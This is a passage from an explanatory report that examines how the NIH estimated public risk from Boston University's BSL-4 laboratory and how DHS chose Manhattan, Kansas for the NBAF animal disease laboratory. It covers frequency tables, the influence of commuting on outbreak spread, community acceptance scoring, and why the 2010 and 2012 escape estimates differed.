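The table gives the main results for the public, from Saris and the NIH guide. The last column gives the chance of at least one occurrence during the laboratory's planned life of 50 years. If something happens once in T years on average, that chance is 1 − e^(−50/T), or about 50/T when T is large.

| Outcome | Estimated frequency | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| An earthquake infects someone nearby with Rift Valley fever | Once in 100,000 years | 0.05% |
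| An earthquake infects someone nearby with Ebola | Once in 6 million years | 0.0008% |
| Someone in the public catches 1918 influenza from an infected person | Once in 550 to 16,000 years | 0.3% to 9% |
| 1918 influenza outbreak of more than 100 cases | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | At most about 9% |
| 1918 influenza outbreak of more than 1,000 cases | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | 0.005% to 0.5% |

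The chance of an outbreak of more than 100 cases over 50 years is at most about 9 percent, because such an outbreak can't be more common than a first secondary infection. The NIH often reported only a broad frequency band, and "once in 100 years" would by itself imply a 39 percent chance.

For SARS and Ebola, the NIH expected one or a few cases at worst, and larger outbreaks less than once in a million years. It estimated that an outbreak of ten plague cases would occur once in 10,000 to 1 million years. Influenza was the exception because each patient infects more people, so an outbreak can grow.

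The sources disagree about which pathogen is most likely to infect the public this way. Saris names 1918 influenza, at once every 550 to 16,000 years. *Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*, presented to the Boston City Council in opposition to the proposed BSL-4 ban, gives that range for Ebola and names plague as the most likely, at once every 518 to 18,000 years. Both were summarizing the same chapter, so one of them probably misread it. The plague range also converts to about 0.3 to 9 percent over 50 years, so the disagreement barely changes the chance of a first public infection. It matters more for what would happen next, because the NIH guide clearly identifies influenza as the worst of the four in that respect.

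The NIH summarized these results as showing an extremely low risk to the public, except from 1918 influenza and SARS, and it considered infections with those two still unlikely in the laboratory's lifetime. "Unlikely" is a fair description of a range with an upper end of 9 percent, but most people would want to know what an infection might lead to before accepting a risk near 9 percent.

### Why a small town was hardly safer

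The 2007 draft used nearly the same number of contacts per person for every site. For the new study, the analysts simulated the population of each site's zip code over one spring weekday and counted everyone with whom a person spent at least ten minutes. People averaged 44.0 contacts in Boston. The average was about 15 percent lower in suburban Tyngsborough (37.6) and roughly half Boston's in rural Peterborough (20.8).

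The NIH found that total infections and deaths did not differ significantly among the three sites, even though each person in Peterborough had half as many contacts, which should have made an outbreak there much less likely to grow. The lower contact rates applied only to residents, and many people commute into and out of both towns. An infected worker might live elsewhere, or infect a colleague who does, and the disease would then continue to spread among people whose contacts do not depend on how quiet the town is. The NIH found that such nonresidents accounted for a significant portion of the infections.

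Residents of the small towns tended to have a lower estimated risk than residents near the Boston site. The NIH inferred that more of the danger from an infected worker in Tyngsborough or Peterborough would fall on people outside the town, particularly in places linked to it by commuting. Moving the laboratory to Peterborough would therefore have changed who faced the risk more than the total risk.

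The study also didn't find that people near the Boston site were at greater risk than people farther away, since an infected worker's contacts could live anywhere in the region. The NIH called the extra risk to neighbors "not obvious" because nobody could predict where infections would occur, but that doesn't show the extra risk was zero. Staff who eat and shop near work would have some contacts there, so neighbors probably do face a little more risk than people across the city.

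The NIH also made the sites look more alike than they may be by pointing out that the uncertainty ranges for the three sites overlapped. Much of each range came from unknowns common to all three, such as how often a worker would hide a needlestick, and if that rate is high at one site, it is high at the others too. Holding those shared unknowns fixed would have shown the effect of location more clearly.

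Some features of the sites were hard to quantify. An aircraft crash was more likely in Boston because of Logan Airport, but fewer wild animals there could have harbored an escaped pathogen. Boston also had far more police, firefighters and emergency medical staff, as well as a public health emergency office. The Research Council's committee approved of having Boston Medical Center, with its isolation rooms, next door. It had warned in 2007, however, that a good hospital nearby doesn't guarantee that doctors will spot an outbreak early, especially where many residents struggle to get care.

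### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation, using invented numbers rather than the NIH's, shows how commuting can cancel most of the benefit of a quiet town. It assumes that an infected person in Boston passes influenza to 2 others on average. If infections fall in proportion to contacts, 15 and 50 percent fewer contacts would lower that average to 1.7 in the suburb and 1 in the rural town. The calculation also assumes that the number each person infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of independent chance events.

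Let p be the chance that one case, infecting R others on average, leads to a sustained outbreak, meaning one that doesn't die out by luck. Each person the first case infects has the same chance p of starting a sustained outbreak, so on average Rp of them will. The outbreak dies out only if none of them does, which under the Poisson assumption has probability e^(−Rp), so 1 − p = e^(−Rp). Solving this for each value of R gives the following results.

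| Setting | Average infected by each case | Chance of a sustained outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| City | 2 | 80% |
| Suburb, with no travel | 1.7 | 69% |
| Rural town, with no travel | 1 | 0% |
| Rural town, with half of contacts at the urban rate | 1.5 | 58% |

When each case infects exactly one other on average, every outbreak eventually dies out, although about one in 12 would reach 100 cases first. A rural town that nobody left would therefore be much safer than Boston. But if half of the worker's contacts happen at the urban rate, the average rises to 1.5, compared with 2 in Boston, and most of the advantage disappears.

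The last row assumes that everyone in the outbreak divides their contacts the way the worker does. More realistically, people infected in the city would go on to infect others at the city's rate. The worker then infects an average of 0.5 people in town and 1 in the city. The chance of a sustained outbreak is about 55 percent if the townspeople never leave, and about 68 percent if they all commute as the worker does. Both figures are much closer to the city's 80 percent than to zero.

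These percentages apply only after a worker has been infected and gone home unnoticed, which the NIH considered rare. The calculation also assumes that the supply of people to infect never runs out, that health officials do nothing and that all contacts are equally risky. In reality, the number of people each patient infects varies more than a Poisson distribution allows. In the 2003 SARS outbreak, a few patients infected many people and most infected nobody, a pattern that makes an outbreak more likely to die out early.

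Whatever the exact numbers, a laboratory's distance from a city protects the city only if few people travel between them. A remote laboratory whose staff commute is somewhat like an urban one. A laboratory could be much safer, even in a city, if its staff stayed on site until they were known to be healthy.

Location also matters more for pathogens that spread less easily. With R at 1.3, a 15 percent cut in contacts lowers the chance of a sustained outbreak from 42 to 18 percent. With R at 3, the same cut lowers it only from 94 to 90 percent. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* found the same pattern in a more detailed simulation of escapes from laboratories in several European cities. With control measures in place and R below 1.5, an outbreak could be 200 to 300 percent more likely in Paris than in Rotterdam, but the gap was much smaller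 at higher values of R.

Most people have either caught or been vaccinated against the H1N1 strain that caused the 2009 pandemic, or live among people who have. According to Pandora Report's *Supplemental Information* (2024), this gives the world's population partial protection against the 1918 influenza strain. Each case would therefore infect fewer people on average in every region, which lowers the total danger, but the remaining danger may depend more on where the first case occurs.

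Evidence from other diseases is mixed. *COVID's collateral damage*, a modeling study of measles in the United States, found that outbreaks starting in rural and urban counties reached equal sizes where vaccination was high. Where vaccination was low, many more people fell ill in urban areas, although the share of the population infected was about the same. *Transmission Dynamics, Heterogeneity and Controllability of SARS-CoV-2* compared a rural and an urban outbreak of COVID-19. The largest clusters were almost the same size, at 44 and 45 infections. But the average chain of infection had about 1.4 people in the rural outbreak and 3.1 in the urban one, which fits the residents' view better, though two outbreaks are too few to settle the question.

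### What the estimates left out

#### Trains and brief contacts

The NIH discussed public transportation and contacts shorter than ten minutes but left both out of its calculations. The residents argued that both omissions favored Boston, where people pass far more strangers in a day. They also objected to using a single zip code, because Boston has more than 30 and people constantly move between them.

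Stephen Eubank, an expert on the NIH's panel who models how disease spreads through social networks, had considered including shorter contacts but concluded that comparing them between urban and rural areas might go beyond what the models could support. The NIH's consultants added that most infections probably come from longer and closer contact. The rural COVID-19 outbreak partly supports this, since household contacts accounted for the largest share of infections there, but a rural outbreak is weak evidence about subways. Many train rides also last longer than ten minutes, so the argument about brief contacts doesn't justify leaving out those rides.

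A better reply is that the NIH took its rates of spread for influenza and SARS partly from outbreaks in cities such as Beijing, Singapore and Toronto, where many people ride trains and buses, so Boston's estimate already includes some infections on public transportation. If so, the omission probably made the rural and suburban estimates too high rather than Boston's too low. The residents would still be right that the study understated the gap between Boston and the other sites, but commuting would still limit that gap.

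#### Human error

The National Research Council's committee was more worried about mistakes by staff. In its last letter, *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011), it found the outbreak modeling satisfactory but doubted several of the accident rates behind it. It thought fear of punishment or stigma might keep workers from reporting needlesticks much more often than the NIH assumed. It also found the assumed failure rates for powered respirators unrealistic. It asked why the NIH had not modeled a worker carrying a pathogen out on a contaminated object, which had caused significant problems at real laboratories.

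The NIH answered that BSL-4 laboratories had recorded no clinical infections in more than 700,000 hours of work. It also argued that it had allowed for human error by assuming that a needlestick would go unreported, and that the rule against working alone made an unreported needlestick less likely. Jaffe told the council that the NIH had dealt with the committee's remaining comments by the time it finished the study. But the final guide still gives the frequency of an undetected and unreported needlestick as once in 100 to 10,000 years, the range the committee had asked the NIH to explain.

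The NIH's assumption about unreported needlesticks is the most serious weakness in the estimates. If workers hide needlesticks ten times as often as the NIH assumed, and nothing else changes, the chance of a public influenza infection over 50 years rises from 0.3–9 percent to 3–60 percent. That error would affect all three sites alike, so it would hardly change the comparison between them. The staff's reporting habits could therefore matter much more than the laboratory's location, which was the main subject of the residents' lawsuit.

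#### No total

The residents also wanted one figure for the total risk. They argued that studying a few events separately understated the danger, because other events add to it and one can trigger another, as a thief might take advantage of an earthquake. The NIH refused to give a total. It said nobody could analyze every event, that adding up only the ones it had studied would mislead people, and that the needlestick and earthquake figures were reasonable approximations of the public's risk.

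The NIH could have given a minimum total, though not an exact one. According to its guide, centrifuge accidents pose about the same risk to the public as needlesticks. If the influenza estimate covers needlesticks alone, adding centrifuge accidents would roughly double it, to between 0.6 and 17 percent over 50 years. A clearly labeled partial sum would have been more useful to residents than separate figures they had to combine themselves.

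#### Deliberate release

The NIH did not estimate how often attacks would occur, following Department of Energy guidance that their likelihood is unknowable. It compared the consequences of an attack with those of the earthquake and concluded that the earthquake was worse, because the earthquake would release everything in the building. Many of the details stayed in the sealed threat assessment. The Research Council's committee complained that the public chapter was frustrating to read because it ended without a conclusion.

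The comparison with an earthquake makes sense for a bomb but not for theft. The earthquake would expose most people outside to less than one particle, while a thief could choose a contagious pathogen, a crowded place and a large dose. The NIH acknowledged that a terrorist could spread a stolen pathogen with a nebulizer and fans, but declined to estimate the consequences because any estimate would be speculative. The sealed study ranked insiders as a greater threat than outsiders. An insider could carry a vial from Peterborough to Boston in an afternoon, so a rural site would offer little protection.

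### Outbreaks beyond the region

The largest influenza outbreak the NIH guide gives a probability for is one of "more than 1,000 cases." Neither the guide nor Saris's ruling gives the probability that the disease would spread beyond New England or become a pandemic. The model counted infections among commuters from outside the three towns, but neither document makes clear whether the model followed an outbreak any farther.

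This gap hardly matters for choosing among the three sites. By the time influenza had infected thousands of people at any of them, travelers would probably have carried it elsewhere, and the starting town would have very little effect on the rest of the pandemic. But the gap matters a great deal for deciding whether to do the research at all, because an outbreak that stops at 1,100 cases and one that infects a billion people both count as "more than 1,000."

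Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of these large outbreaks became a pandemic and that each pandemic killed 10 million people. The NIH's range of 0.005 to 0.5 percent for the chance of such an outbreak over the laboratory's 50-year lifetime would then imply an average of 50 to 5,000 deaths, before counting any lives its research might save. Nearly all of those deaths would be far from Boston, Tyngsborough and Peterborough.

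## How was Kansas chosen for the animal disease laboratory, and who was asked?

In Boston, the university and the NIH chose a site and left the neighbors to react. For the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead invited states and universities to compete, and gave them points for "community acceptance." Kansas won in January 2009 after offering land, money and strong official support. But a foot-and-mouth outbreak would threaten herds and meat exports across the country, and most of the people who depend on those live far from the site in Manhattan, Kansas.

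### The case for leaving Plum Island

The United States has been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929, and from 1937 federal law kept live-virus research off the mainland. Federal scientists have worked on the disease since 1954 at the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, on an 840-acre island 1.5 miles off the tip of Long Island, New York. The National Academies, which advise the government, said the island was originally chosen because it had no livestock outside the laboratory and people could reach it only by ferry or helicopter.

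By the 2000s the Plum Island laboratory was wearing out, and it had no BSL-4 rooms. A 2004 presidential directive called for modern laboratories to study foreign animal diseases, including those that people can catch. Some of these, such as Nipah virus, require BSL-4, and no American laboratory could keep infected cattle or pigs at that level. DHS, which had taken over Plum Island from the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) in 2003, proposed a new building of about 500,000 square feet.

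A new building on Plum Island remained an option until the end. In its *Record of Decision for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2009), DHS explained that refurbishing the island's old laboratory would cost more than building a new one beside it. DHS favored the mainland because it wanted the laboratory near related research and skilled staff. It also believed that containment had improved enough in 50 years to make the work safe there, and Canada was already doing such work on its mainland. New York's congressional delegation also made clear that it would not accept a BSL-4 laboratory on the island, according to KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess*.

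Critics of the move saw the water around Plum Island as one more barrier if all the others failed. DHS's own environmental study partly supported their view, finding that a release would do slightly less harm on the island because the pathogen would be less likely to become established. GAO told Congress in 2008 that DHS lacked evidence that scientists could do foot-and-mouth research safely on the mainland.

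Before May 2008, the secretary of agriculture could allow the live virus on the mainland only after finding the research necessary and in the public interest. That month's farm bill removed this judgment by ordering the secretary to issue a permit for one successor to Plum Island, before DHS had picked a site. Later in 2008, however, Congress barred DHS from spending its NBAF money on construction until it had assessed whether the work would be safe on the mainland and GAO had reviewed the assessment.

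### The competition

DHS invited bids in January 2006 and had 29 by the end of March, most of them from consortia of universities, state agencies and companies. It kept 18 sites that August. Mississippi withdrew one, and evaluation teams visited the other 17 in the spring of 2007.

Committees of federal employees scored each site on four criteria: nearby research, the local workforce, the land and building conditions, and community acceptance. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility Site Selection Process* (2010) reports that research counted most and the other three counted equally. DHS's *Final Selection Memorandum* (2007) gives the scores but not the exact weights. Weights of 40 percent for research and 20 percent for each of the others reproduce all 17 averages. The table shows the scores of the five finalists and of Plum Island, which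 DHS added itself and scored a year later in its *Memorandum for the Record* (2008).

| Site | Research | Workforce | Land and building | Community acceptance | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butner, North Carolina | 96 | 93 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| Manhattan, Kansas | 94 | 83 | 91 | 94 | 91 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 87 | 91 | 95 | 93 | 91 |
| Athens, Georgia | 88 | 85 | 97 | 90 | 90 |
| Plum Island, New York | 86 | 83 | 82 | 74 | 83 |
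| Flora, Mississippi | 72 | 75 | 93 | 93 | 81 |

Jay Cohen, the DHS under secretary who made the choice, didn't have to follow the scores. Thirteen sites had scored higher than Flora, but he advanced it because Battelle, a research organization in the Mississippi consortium, promised to bring in scientists and train staff. He also preferred Manhattan to another Kansas site, Leavenworth, which had scored a point higher but was next to a prison. The Manhattan site was on the Kansas State University campus, close to the veterinary college and beside the new Biosecurity Research Institute, where scientists could already study large animals at BSL-3.

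For the final round, a steering committee replaced numerical ratings with colors. It concluded that the chance of a release was the same at every site, and that foot-and-mouth disease would close export markets wherever it broke out. Because the committee found so little difference in risk, it gave the most weight to nearby research and unanimously recommended Manhattan.

The argument about exports therefore mattered a great deal, but it was only partly right. DHS relied on a letter from Bernard Vallat, head of the World Organization for Animal Health, which sets the international standards that importing countries use. Vallat wrote that a country loses its disease-free status as soon as it reports a case, whether on an island or the mainland, and he thought the authorities' response mattered more than the location. But he also explained that a country can regain its status, as Britain did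 after the 2007 outbreak, by sealing off a zone around the cases and showing that the disease has stopped spreading. That should be much easier on an island without cattle than in Kansas. DHS estimated that export bans could cost up to $4.2 billion regardless of the site, but the cost would depend on how long the bans lasted.

Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi raised a similar objection. He asked DHS to give more weight to the consequences of a release at each site, instead of relying on the finding that a release was equally likely at all of them. DHS answered that it had studied the consequences and that the loss of exports would be the main one at any site.

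### What "community acceptance" measured

In its *Notice of Request for Expression of Interest for Potential Sites*, DHS at first described community acceptance only in terms of letters of support from governments, farm groups, industry and universities. By 2007, reviewers assessing community acceptance looked at who had endorsed the bid, what money or other help the bidder offered, how it planned to inform the public, and whether media coverage was favorable.

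DHS didn't poll residents or ask any community to vote. It also counted a state's generosity as a sign of local acceptance, so an offer to pay for utilities could raise the same score that a protest would lower. Bidders had to describe any known opposition and how they planned to "manage" it, a word that Indy Week, a North Carolina newspaper, remarked on.

The letters were evidence of support but did not amount to consent. They bound nobody, and DHS did not require one from any particular town or county. Officials do represent their residents, and DHS needed some way to judge local opinion in the 17 places it was comparing. But the officials endorsed the laboratory too early. Bidders submitted their evidence of support by February 2007, and DHS didn't publish a draft of its environmental study until June 2008, so for 16 months it relied on endorsements from people who had not seen its analysis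 of the danger.

Local opposition could weigh far more than the criterion's apparent 20 percent. Madison, Wisconsin, averaged 85, four points above Flora, but Cohen rejected it because he thought nothing could make up for the local hostility. The county board had voted against the laboratory, and the Dunn town board, which also opposed it, could in practice block the site by withholding approval for sewer service. In California, the Tracy city council voted 3–1 against a site owned by the Department of Energy, and Cohen rejected it too, mainly because of the opposition. Protesters met the visiting teams in Missouri and in Kentucky, where the bidders proposed to take land from about ten family farms for an access road.

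In these cases local people could refuse the laboratory, though DHS had never formally given them that choice. Cohen's reasons were mostly practical, as he worried that opponents would prolong the environmental review, withhold services or stop construction. DHS was in effect estimating how much local people would obstruct the project, so a community that disliked the laboratory but kept quiet would have scored well.

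### Butner and Manhattan

The Butner bid shows that an early endorsement could mean little. Its acceptance score of 95 was the highest of the 17 sites, and DHS praised its publicity as "active, broad, and largely successful." Representative Brad Miller, who had backed the bid, recalled that local officials were all enthusiastic at first, according to Picayune Item's *Feds say proposed biohazard lab in NC had wide support*.

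Residents then organized against the laboratory. The site was next to a youth detention center, in a county with several state institutions, and people told DHS that its study had paid too little attention to those who lived in such places and could not simply leave. The local governments turned against the laboratory, including those of two towns in the south of the county. The city council of Raleigh, 36 miles away, also turned against it because it worried about the water flowing into the city's main reservoir. Miller withdrew his support, saying he would not work to bring the laboratory to "a community that does not want it." He didn't accept all the arguments against it, but he thought the local governments' opposition was reason enough.

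The consortium also lost its public money for an "education" campaign because of the opposition, Indy Week reported. With few elected officials still supporting it, the consortium suspended its bid before DHS chose a winner.

If Butner's acceptance score had dropped to 75, the same as Madison's, its average would have fallen from about 94 to about 90, just below Manhattan's. So local opposition could have cost Butner first place under DHS's own formula. Raleigh had no permit to grant or refuse, but its council could still weaken the bid because the bid depended on looking popular. In the Boston dispute, nobody outside the city had comparable influence.

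Athens also faced local opposition. Georgia's politicians continued to support the bid, but DHS noted a "well organized, vocal opposition group" and many hostile comments at public meetings. It gave the opposition as one reason for rejecting the site, along with weaker related research and a less generous offer from the state.

Manhattan's supporters stayed united. Kansas State University and the Kansas Bioscience Authority, a state body, had formed the consortium, and the legislature authorized a gift of 48 acres, expandable to 70. The consortium also offered the use of the Biosecurity Research Institute and money, and suggested spending $14.15 million of the money on utilities. In 2007 DHS reported that the laboratory had broad support from business, farming and political leaders and "no known public opposition."

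The lack of known opposition may reflect real enthusiasm, since Manhattan is a university town with a large veterinary school and the site had hosted animal research since the 1970s. But the same conditions would make opposition slow to appear, because the town's main institutions all wanted the laboratory. DHS had no evidence to show which explanation was right.

### Objections from Kansas and Texas

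Some opponents in Kansas formed a group called No NBAF in Kansas. At the 2008 hearings and in written comments, people pointed to the number of cattle in the region and what a release would cost their owners. R-CALF USA, a national ranchers' organization, opposed moving the virus to the mainland.

After DHS named Manhattan as its preferred site in December 2008, about 60 people and organizations sent comments. Most opposed the choice, and many wanted DHS to upgrade Plum Island instead. The comments are weak evidence of opinion in Kansas, because there were so few and they came from around the country, some from losing bidders. They do show that the "very strong community acceptance" DHS described was mainly acceptance by officials and organized interests. DHS found nothing substantially new in the comments and published its final decision four days after the comment period closed.

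Occupational Health & Safety's *Kansas Reported Winner of Federal Animal Disease Lab* (2008) said that losing bidders Texas and Mississippi might challenge the choice. Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi pointed out that the laboratory would cost about $65 million less to build at Flora, according to DHS figures. DHS replied that the offer of the Biosecurity Research Institute helped make Manhattan one of the cheapest sites overall.

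The Texas consortium argued that DHS had misjudged its research, workforce and costs, and had not properly studied the danger from tornadoes. It also objected to how DHS had handled the states' financial offers. In September 2008 Texas had promised to seek another $56.3 million, but DHS refused to count this because it went beyond clarifying the state's earlier offer. DHS added that Manhattan would have been the better value anyway. The consortium sued in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims in 2009, and the court dismissed the case that year. Unlike the Boston plaintiffs, the consortium wanted the laboratory, so it had an interest in showing that Kansas was dangerous but not in arguing that ranchers elsewhere should have had a say.

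Seventeen members of Congress from Texas and Georgia asked the DHS Office of Inspector General to investigate. They had some grounds for suspicion. Cohen had met elected officials backing four of the five finalist bids, despite his staff's warnings about how it would look. He had also reappointed a scientist on the Kansas Bioscience Authority's board to a DHS advisory committee. The investigators found no evidence of bias and judged the process fair, though they thought DHS might have done better to limit the meetings.

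### The people outside the competition

About 10 percent of American cattle live within 200 miles of Manhattan, Kansas, and about 45 percent live in the seven states that DHS later modeled as the likely area of an outbreak, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). A cattle owner in one of the other states could lose animals or export sales because of an accident in Kansas, but had no part in the decision to invite the laboratory there.

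DHS gave such people some consideration. It wanted bidders to show that national farm associations supported their site or at least did not oppose it, and it asked about support from neighboring states. But each consortium gathered its own endorsements and had an incentive to look for friendly ones. Anyone could also comment on the environmental study. More than 1,770 people attended the 13 public meetings on the draft in 2008, and DHS counted over 5,400 separate comments. It held all the meetings near the six candidate sites or in Washington, D.C., so a rancher in Nebraska had to travel to speak at one. Nobody who attended got a vote on the decision.

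Consumers had even less of a role. DHS's list of groups whose support mattered included chambers of commerce and school districts, but no one representing people who buy meat. GAO later criticized DHS's economic analysis for leaving out an outbreak's effect on the domestic market.

Foreign governments had no say either. Vallat was answering a question about trade rules, and he could not accept a risk on behalf of other countries. Importing countries can protect their herds by banning American meat once an outbreak starts. A ban would help Canada and Mexico less, because the disease might cross a land border before anyone noticed it.

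### Congress withholds the money

Members of Congress represent ranchers and consumers in every state, and GAO's criticism gave them a reason to use their control over the construction budget. Section 560 of Public Law 111-83, the DHS spending law for fiscal year 2010, barred DHS from using that year's money to build NBAF on the mainland until it had met two conditions.

The first condition was a risk assessment specific to the Manhattan site. DHS had to estimate how far the virus would travel after a laboratory spill, how the disease would spread among animals in the area, and what the outbreak would cost. It also had to pay the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate this work, then give Congress both the assessment and the evaluation. The second condition was a report on how the government would issue the permit for the live virus and plan for an emergency with city, regional and state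 officials. Construction money would become available 30 days after DHS had met both conditions.

This did more for distant cattle owners than the site competition had. DHS at first proposed to concentrate almost entirely on airborne foot-and-mouth virus. The National Academies pushed it to consider other pathogens and other escape routes, such as wastewater and contaminated objects, and to include national and international economic effects. When the reviewers found in 2010 that DHS had underestimated the risks, Congress imposed another hold. In 2011 it passed a law requiring DHS to revise the assessment and complete half of the design work before construction could begin. DHS also strengthened the building against tornadoes.

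But Congress had required only a review, which did not have to be favorable. The reviewers had no authority to say whether Manhattan was a suitable place. In 2012 they still thought DHS's new, much lower estimate of the chance of an escape was unreliable. Gregory Baecher, who chaired the committee, said it was up to Congress whether to order another analysis. Kansas's governor and senators replied that DHS had met the legal requirements and should start building, according to KCUR. DHS had met those requirements, and although ranchers in other states had gained a more careful study and a safer design through Congress, they had no power to refuse the laboratory.

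### The finished laboratory

The project ran far behind schedule and over budget. In 2006, DHS estimated that the building would cost $451 million, excluding site-specific costs such as utilities. The estimate rose to as much as $775 million by 2010 and $1.14 billion by 2012. DHS once planned to open the laboratory in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility*. Instead, main construction began that year and ended in 2022, at a cost of $1.25 billion, according to *The future home of the world's most dangerous pathogens* (Scoles, 2022). Scoles found that some Kansas residents still had safety questions, which the staff were trying to answer.

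DHS managed the construction, but USDA took responsibility for running the laboratory, so foot-and-mouth research is returning to the department that ran Plum Island until 2003. The two departments held an opening ceremony in May 2023. USDA's *NBAF Document Library* includes their memorandum of agreement and the 2009 decision to build in Manhattan, Kansas.

After its opening ceremony, the laboratory still needs authorization to work with some of the pathogens it was built to hold. The 2008 farm bill entitles NBAF to a permit for live foot-and-mouth virus, and the secretary of agriculture confirmed in January 2009 that USDA would comply. The laboratory must also be registered to possess the virus, which is a select agent. When Scoles visited, scientists also planned to study African and classical swine fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, Japanese encephalitis and Nipah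 virus. A registration covers only the select agents it names, so staff need separate approval for each one they add.

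## How likely was an escape from the Kansas laboratory, and why did the estimates differ?

Congress made the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assess the Manhattan site twice before construction could begin. The numbers in the first assessment, from 2010, implied a chance of nearly 70 percent that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection during the laboratory's planned 50 years. In the second, from 2012, DHS put the chance of an escape at about 0.11 percent. Improvements to the building's design can explain only part of the drop. DHS had also changed its assumptions about masks, mistakes and quantities of virus, and the National Research Council thought many of the new assumptions were too optimistic.

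### The 2010 estimate

DHS's contractors estimated the risks of various accidents but did not add them up over the laboratory's lifetime. DHS told the reviewers that NBAF would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the danger of the virus arriving from somewhere else. The reviewers then added up the risks, and the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) gives the result as a nearly 70 percent chance of an escape, with losses of $9 billion to $50 billion. Two years earlier, DHS had estimated that export bans would cost at most $4.2 billion.

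DHS's estimates implied a 70 percent chance of at least one escape in 50 years. If the chance was the same every year, that amounts to about 2.4 percent a year, or one escape every 42 years on average, since (1 − 0.024)^50 is about 0.3. The 50-year figure was useful because a risk of 2.4 percent a year is easy to dismiss as low. In Boston, the NIH refused to add up its scenarios.

The 70 percent estimate came from two kinds of accident. In one, the virus would leave the building on a contaminated object, such as a boot or a tool. In the other, a worker without a respirator would breathe in the virus and carry it out in their nose. Foot-and-mouth virus almost never makes people ill, so the worker would feel fine and might go near cattle.

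The reviewers rejected DHS's comparison of the laboratory with outside sources of the virus because DHS had never estimated how likely the virus was to arrive from those sources. They also thought DHS had missed one of the most important routes of escape. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* explains that staff normally wash large-animal pens every day, which throws virus, dust and dander into the air. Because the room itself is the main container for the virus, all of this ends up in the air filters. The reviewers concluded that the risk and the cost could both be significantly higher than DHS had estimated.

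The 70 percent figure was only a total of DHS's numbers, which the reviewers did not fully trust. KCUR's *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release* (2012) attributed the figure to the National Academy of Sciences, which makes it look better supported than it was.

### Where the risk went

For the revision, DHS's contractors modeled 142 events that could release the virus. The National Research Council puts their combined probability at about 0.11 percent over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The estimated annual risk was about 1,100 times lower than before the revision.

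The estimate for ordinary accidents fell much further. The 2010 figure came from releases through contaminated objects and unmasked workers, but in the 2012 version earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than ordinary accidents to cause a release. That leaves about a 0.005 percent chance of a release from an ordinary accident over 50 years. Ron Trewyn, Kansas State University's vice president for research, gave KCUR a figure of 0.008 percent. By either figure, DHS had cut its estimate of the annual rate of such releases at least 15,000-fold in less than two years.

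#### A stronger building

By 2012 the architects had finished 65 percent of the design, and DHS's contractors had much better plans to work from. The most obvious improvement, stronger protection against tornadoes, made the building safer but explains little or none of the drop in estimated risk. *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases* (Pendell, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first design could withstand winds of 90 miles per hour and the later one 228. However, the 70 percent estimate did not include tornadoes, and the contractors did not count the stronger walls when they estimated tornado releases in 2012.

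#### Masks

A new mask rule mattered more. In the 2012 assessment, everyone who handles infected animals always wears an N95 respirator, a close-fitting filter mask. Work without respirators had contributed about half of the 2010 risk, and the National Research Council suspected that this was why DHS had added the rule. But even if masks removed that half, the remaining risk of 1.2 percent a year would add up to about 45 percent over 50 years.

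The contractors also assumed that the masks would fail only 2.5 percent of the time. They used a tenth of the published failure rate for badly fitting masks, which was about 25 percent, reasoning that NBAF would require a good fit. The reviewers doubted this, especially for people doing heavy physical work with large animals. They also found that a study of workers after Hurricane Katrina, which DHS had cited for the 2.5 percent, had reported a failure rate of around 75 percent.

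Some of the reviewers' evidence about masks, however, suggests that the 2010 figure may have been too high. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere had considered N95 respirators and decided they were unnecessary. In experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright, in the United Kingdom, showering and changing clothes were enough to stop people from carrying a couple of strains from one animal room to another. If the same is true of other strains, DHS probably exaggerated the danger from unmasked workers in 2010. A fair total might then have been well below 70 percent, although including the missing pen-washing scenario would raise it.

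#### Virus and mistakes

For accidents such as a spilled shipment, the contractors assumed about 36,000 infectious units of virus per milliliter of fluid. Scientists who grow the virus in cell cultures, as they do daily in such laboratories, typically get 100,000 to 10 million, and occasionally 100 million. The reviewers judged the assumed concentration at least 100 times too low for this kind of work. They attributed the low figure to DHS's reliance on one type of cell, which a 1966 paper had recommended. For the air in animal rooms, the contractors relied on two studies of exhaled virus and left out at least four others that had found much more. The contractors also ignored virus from urine, feces, saliva and feed dust.

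They were just as optimistic about the staff. In at least one pathway, they assumed with little justification that NBAF workers would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled people at similar facilities.

Errors like these compound because the contractors multiplied their inputs together. If four inputs are each ten times too low, the result is 10,000 times too low, which is nearly enough to explain a 15,000-fold drop. The reviewers had time to check only a sample of the calculations, so they could not determine how much each assumption had contributed.

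### When one mistake defeats two barriers

DHS's contractors assumed that failures were independent, meaning that one failure never made another more likely. In an example with invented numbers, suppose the virus can reach cattle only if three barriers fail: a worker's mask, the shower on the way out, and a rule that staff stay away from livestock for several days. Each barrier fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

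But an exhausted worker might fit the mask badly and also cut the shower short. If the same lapse always causes both failures, the mask and the shower amount to a single barrier. The chance of an escape is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher even though each barrier on its own is as reliable as before.

Even uncommon shared lapses can make it much more likely that all three barriers fail. If a tenth of mask failures and shower failures come from a shared lapse, the two fail together about 0.108 percent of the time instead of 0.01 percent. All three barriers then fail about 11 times in a million, which is 11 times the original estimate. If every failure comes from a cause that defeats all three barriers, the chance is one in 100.

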